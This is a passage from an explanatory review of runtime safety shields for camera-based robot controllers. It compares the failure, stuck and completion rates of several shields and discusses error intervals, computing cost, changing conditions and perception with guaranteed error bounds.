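Scarbro and Mangal took the error rates for this test from earlier data on a real taxiing network. They trained one controller without a shield and then combined it with five shields. The table shows each shield at the threshold that gave it the fewest failures.

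| Shield | Failed | Stuck | Completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Latest reading only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% |
| Support-based | 9% | 91% | 0% |
| Single belief, error rates taken as exact | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| Sample of possible beliefs | 26.5% | 26.5% | 47% |
| Interval shield | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |

Carr and colleagues' support-based shield had no winning support on this task, because the network confuses states often enough that every action is always unsafe in at least one possible state. The shield that used only the latest reading did no better, because a single image leaves several positions possible.

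The interval shield had the best balance in this table, but its advantage over the single-belief shield is less certain than it looks. With β = 0.90, the single-belief shield failed in 36% of runs, got stuck in 1% and completed 63%. Out of 100 runs, the interval shield would have about ten fewer failures but also about ten fewer completions. Which shield is better depends on how much worse a failure is than getting stuck.

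The 25.5% is also the lowest of nine results, one for each threshold tested, so it may be partly due to chance. At the stricter threshold of 0.95, the interval shield failed in 34% of runs. In another test, with error rates chosen to cause failures, its best failure rate was 27%, compared with 29.5% for the single-belief shield. In those settings, the interval shield got stuck in 19.5% of runs and the single-belief shield in 0.5%.

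All of these runs drew the readings at random, using error rates inside the intervals, so they show how the shield behaves when its assumptions hold, but not whether a real camera would satisfy those assumptions. The model also draws each reading independently, although consecutive images look alike. If a shadow on the taxiway makes the network misread one image, it will probably misread the next few as well, and the shield will count them as independent evidence for the wrong state.

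### A direct comparison with conformal shielding

In a separate test, Scarbro and Mangal used the simulated images and conformal sets from the 2025 study. The network makes different errors on these images, so the results aren't comparable with those in the previous table.

| Shield | Failed | Stuck | Completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conformal, 99.5% confidence | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |
| Conformal, 95% confidence | 75% | 0% | 25% |
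| Interval, β = 0.90 | 32% | 46% | 22% |
| Single belief, β = 0.95 | 47% | 15% | 38% |

At 99.5% confidence, the conformal shield has by far the lowest failure rate, but almost entirely because it left 171 of its 200 runs stuck. Of the 29 runs that didn't get stuck, 25 (86%) failed, compared with 59% of such runs for the interval shield and 55% for the single-belief shield.

The conformal shield interprets each image on its own, so it can't use the previous position to rule out an implausible reading. It also treats all states in the prediction set alike, even if one is far more likely than the rest. Conformal prediction doesn't require either choice, and a shield could combine the sets with a record of past states. The test compares the methods as if the states visited didn't change, so it doesn't measure the effect of such a change.

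### Too few labels, or images that don't contain the answer

When a camera-based shield fails or gets stuck, the designer needs to know why, because the possible causes call for different solutions.

One cause is a shortage of labelled images. In the 2025 study, the 825 test images average about 55 per state. If the network made no mistakes on a state's 55 images, its true error rate there could still be as high as 6.5%, by the usual 95% interval. With 500 images per state, the limit would fall to 0.7%. Each label also requires the true state. A simulator provides this automatically, but on a real taxiway someone has to measure it, including in positions where a plane shouldn't be.

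Another cause is ambiguity, which more labels can't fix. If two positions produce nearly identical images, even a million examples will only give a more precise estimate of how often the network confuses them. This seems to be the main problem on the taxiing task, where Scarbro and Mangal found that changing the width of the intervals affected the results much less than changing the threshold β. They conclude that the shield can't recover information the sensor never supplied. A better camera, a second sensor or painted markings could supply it.

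Their other three tasks differ in how much information a reading gives about the state. Each table cell shows the share of runs that failed and the share that got stuck, at the setting with the fewest failures.

| Task | States | Readings | Support-based | Single belief | Interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obstacle: cross a grid with obstacles | 50 | 3 | 1% / 99% | 16% / 52.5% | 5.5% / 80.5% |
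| CartPole: balance a pole on a cart | 82 | 82 | 1.5% / 0% | 1.5% / 0% | Too slow |
| Refuel: cross a grid without running out of fuel | 344 | 29 | Too many supports | 0% / 84% | Too slow |

In CartPole, a reading almost identifies the state, so every shield that could run did well and tracking the history added little. In Obstacle, 50 states share three readings, and the only way to fail rarely was to stop most of the time. For Refuel, Scarbro and Mangal hid the readings that would have revealed a crash or an empty tank. At a threshold of 0.5, a shield that used only the latest reading then completed 97% of runs, failed in 3% and never got stuck. It probably intervened rarely at that low threshold, and the controller was already fairly safe without it.

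### Excess caution and computing time

A shield can also get stuck because its calculation is too pessimistic. The interval shield stores only a lower and an upper limit on each state's probability, so it considers combinations of probabilities that can't occur together. To measure the effect, Scarbro and Mangal compared the shield's worst-case scores with the lowest scores they could find by sampling possible beliefs. The shield's scores were about 0.05 lower on average. It could therefore score an action at 0.88 when the true score is 0.93, and the action would fail a threshold of 0.90. Sampling can miss the worst belief, so the true gap may be smaller.

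It also allows the error rates to change at every step within their intervals. If the rates are constant, this is more cautious than necessary, and the average gap grows to about 0.06. A tighter calculation would reduce this kind of caution without new data but take longer.

The computation is already slow. For each new reading, it has to solve linear programs to find the lower and upper limits for every state, and each linear program grows with the number of states. On the taxiing task, a decision took 83 milliseconds on a server processor, compared with 9 microseconds for the single-belief shield. That would be fast enough for a slow-moving plane, but the method was practical only for the tasks with 16 and 50 states, not for those with 82 or 344.

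The CartPole model has 82 states because it divides position, speed, angle and rate of turn into three bins each. The interval method can't handle even this coarse grid, whereas shields with known states can use grids of millions of cells. Scarbro and Mangal's faster alternative, which uses a sample of possible beliefs, ran on all four tasks. It took 21 milliseconds per decision on taxiing and 384 on Refuel, but it comes without the proof because the sample may miss the most dangerous belief.

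### When the conditions change

Intervals account for the uncertainty in estimating each error rate from a limited number of images, but not for changes in the rates after data collection. If all the images show a dry taxiway in sunlight, the intervals don't measure how the network performs in fog. Collecting more images in sunlight would narrow the intervals but make them no more relevant to fog.

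*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) studies this in a simulated car that follows another car. The car uses two neural networks, YOLO to detect objects and LaneNet to find lane markings. Rain and fog increase their errors, and in one foggy scene YOLO fails to detect the car ahead. The method corrects the estimate that the controller receives, rather than blocking actions. Another network, trained on images from the expected weather conditions, calculates which true states could have produced the current reading, and the controller acts on the most dangerous of them. If a reading of 30 metres could mean a true distance anywhere from 22 to 38 metres, the car brakes as if the distance were 22.

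Miao and colleagues tested 45 scenarios in which the uncorrected car had violated a safety rule. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of them and increased the average completion time by only 2.8%. In the other 12, the calculated set of states probably didn't contain the true state. The guarantee holds only if the set always contains the true state, and the network that produces the set also learns from data. Someone also has to decide in advance which weather conditions matter.

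Another approach is to detect the change while the robot is running. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) starts with a shield that checks for danger in the compressed state of a world model. After each step, the method compares the state the model predicted with the state it infers from the new image. The difference sets the radius of a region around the next prediction. The shield then rates the proposed action by the most dangerous point it finds in that region, so large recent errors make it more cautious.

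In one test, a simulated car learned from 1,500 recorded runs to avoid obstacles, then entered an area where it moved 1.5 times as fast. Earlier shields of this type let it crash. One treated disagreement between several predictors as a warning sign, but the predictors were all wrong in the same way and so hardly disagreed. Cao and Bansal's new method detected the larger errors and steered the car away in time. They also report fewer failures in further simulations and on real hardware.

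Their guarantee is about the radius rather than about safety. It limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius:

α + α′ + (max(α, 1 − α) + λ) / (Tλ)

Here α is the target rate, α′ is a tolerance from the calibration runs, λ is the speed of adjustment and T is the number of steps. With α = 0.1, α′ = 0.05 and λ = 0.05, the bound is above 100% after 20 steps, and therefore uninformative, but falls to 24.5% after 200. It holds with a chosen probability, and only if the new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs. The shield's interventions may prevent this. The bound also doesn't cover errors in the network that estimates how dangerous a state is.

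The radius also stays small if the model overlooks an obstacle both in its prediction and in the new image.

### Images with a guaranteed error

A guaranteed maximum error for the camera would avoid most of these problems, because a shield could then treat it like any other sensor with a known maximum error. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) achieves this in a narrow setting. It uses a target whose exact shape is known and an event camera, which records changes in brightness instead of complete pictures. The method calculates every image the target could produce from a range of camera positions, then returns a range of positions guaranteed to contain the true one. Noisier images give a wider range. The method worked on both real and synthetic images.

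A shield for a robot arm or a docking vehicle could enlarge its safety margins by the width of that range, as the arm's shield already does for errors in measuring a person's joints. This would suit a marked docking station or a landing pad, but not a pedestrian, whose shape and clothing nobody can specify in advance.
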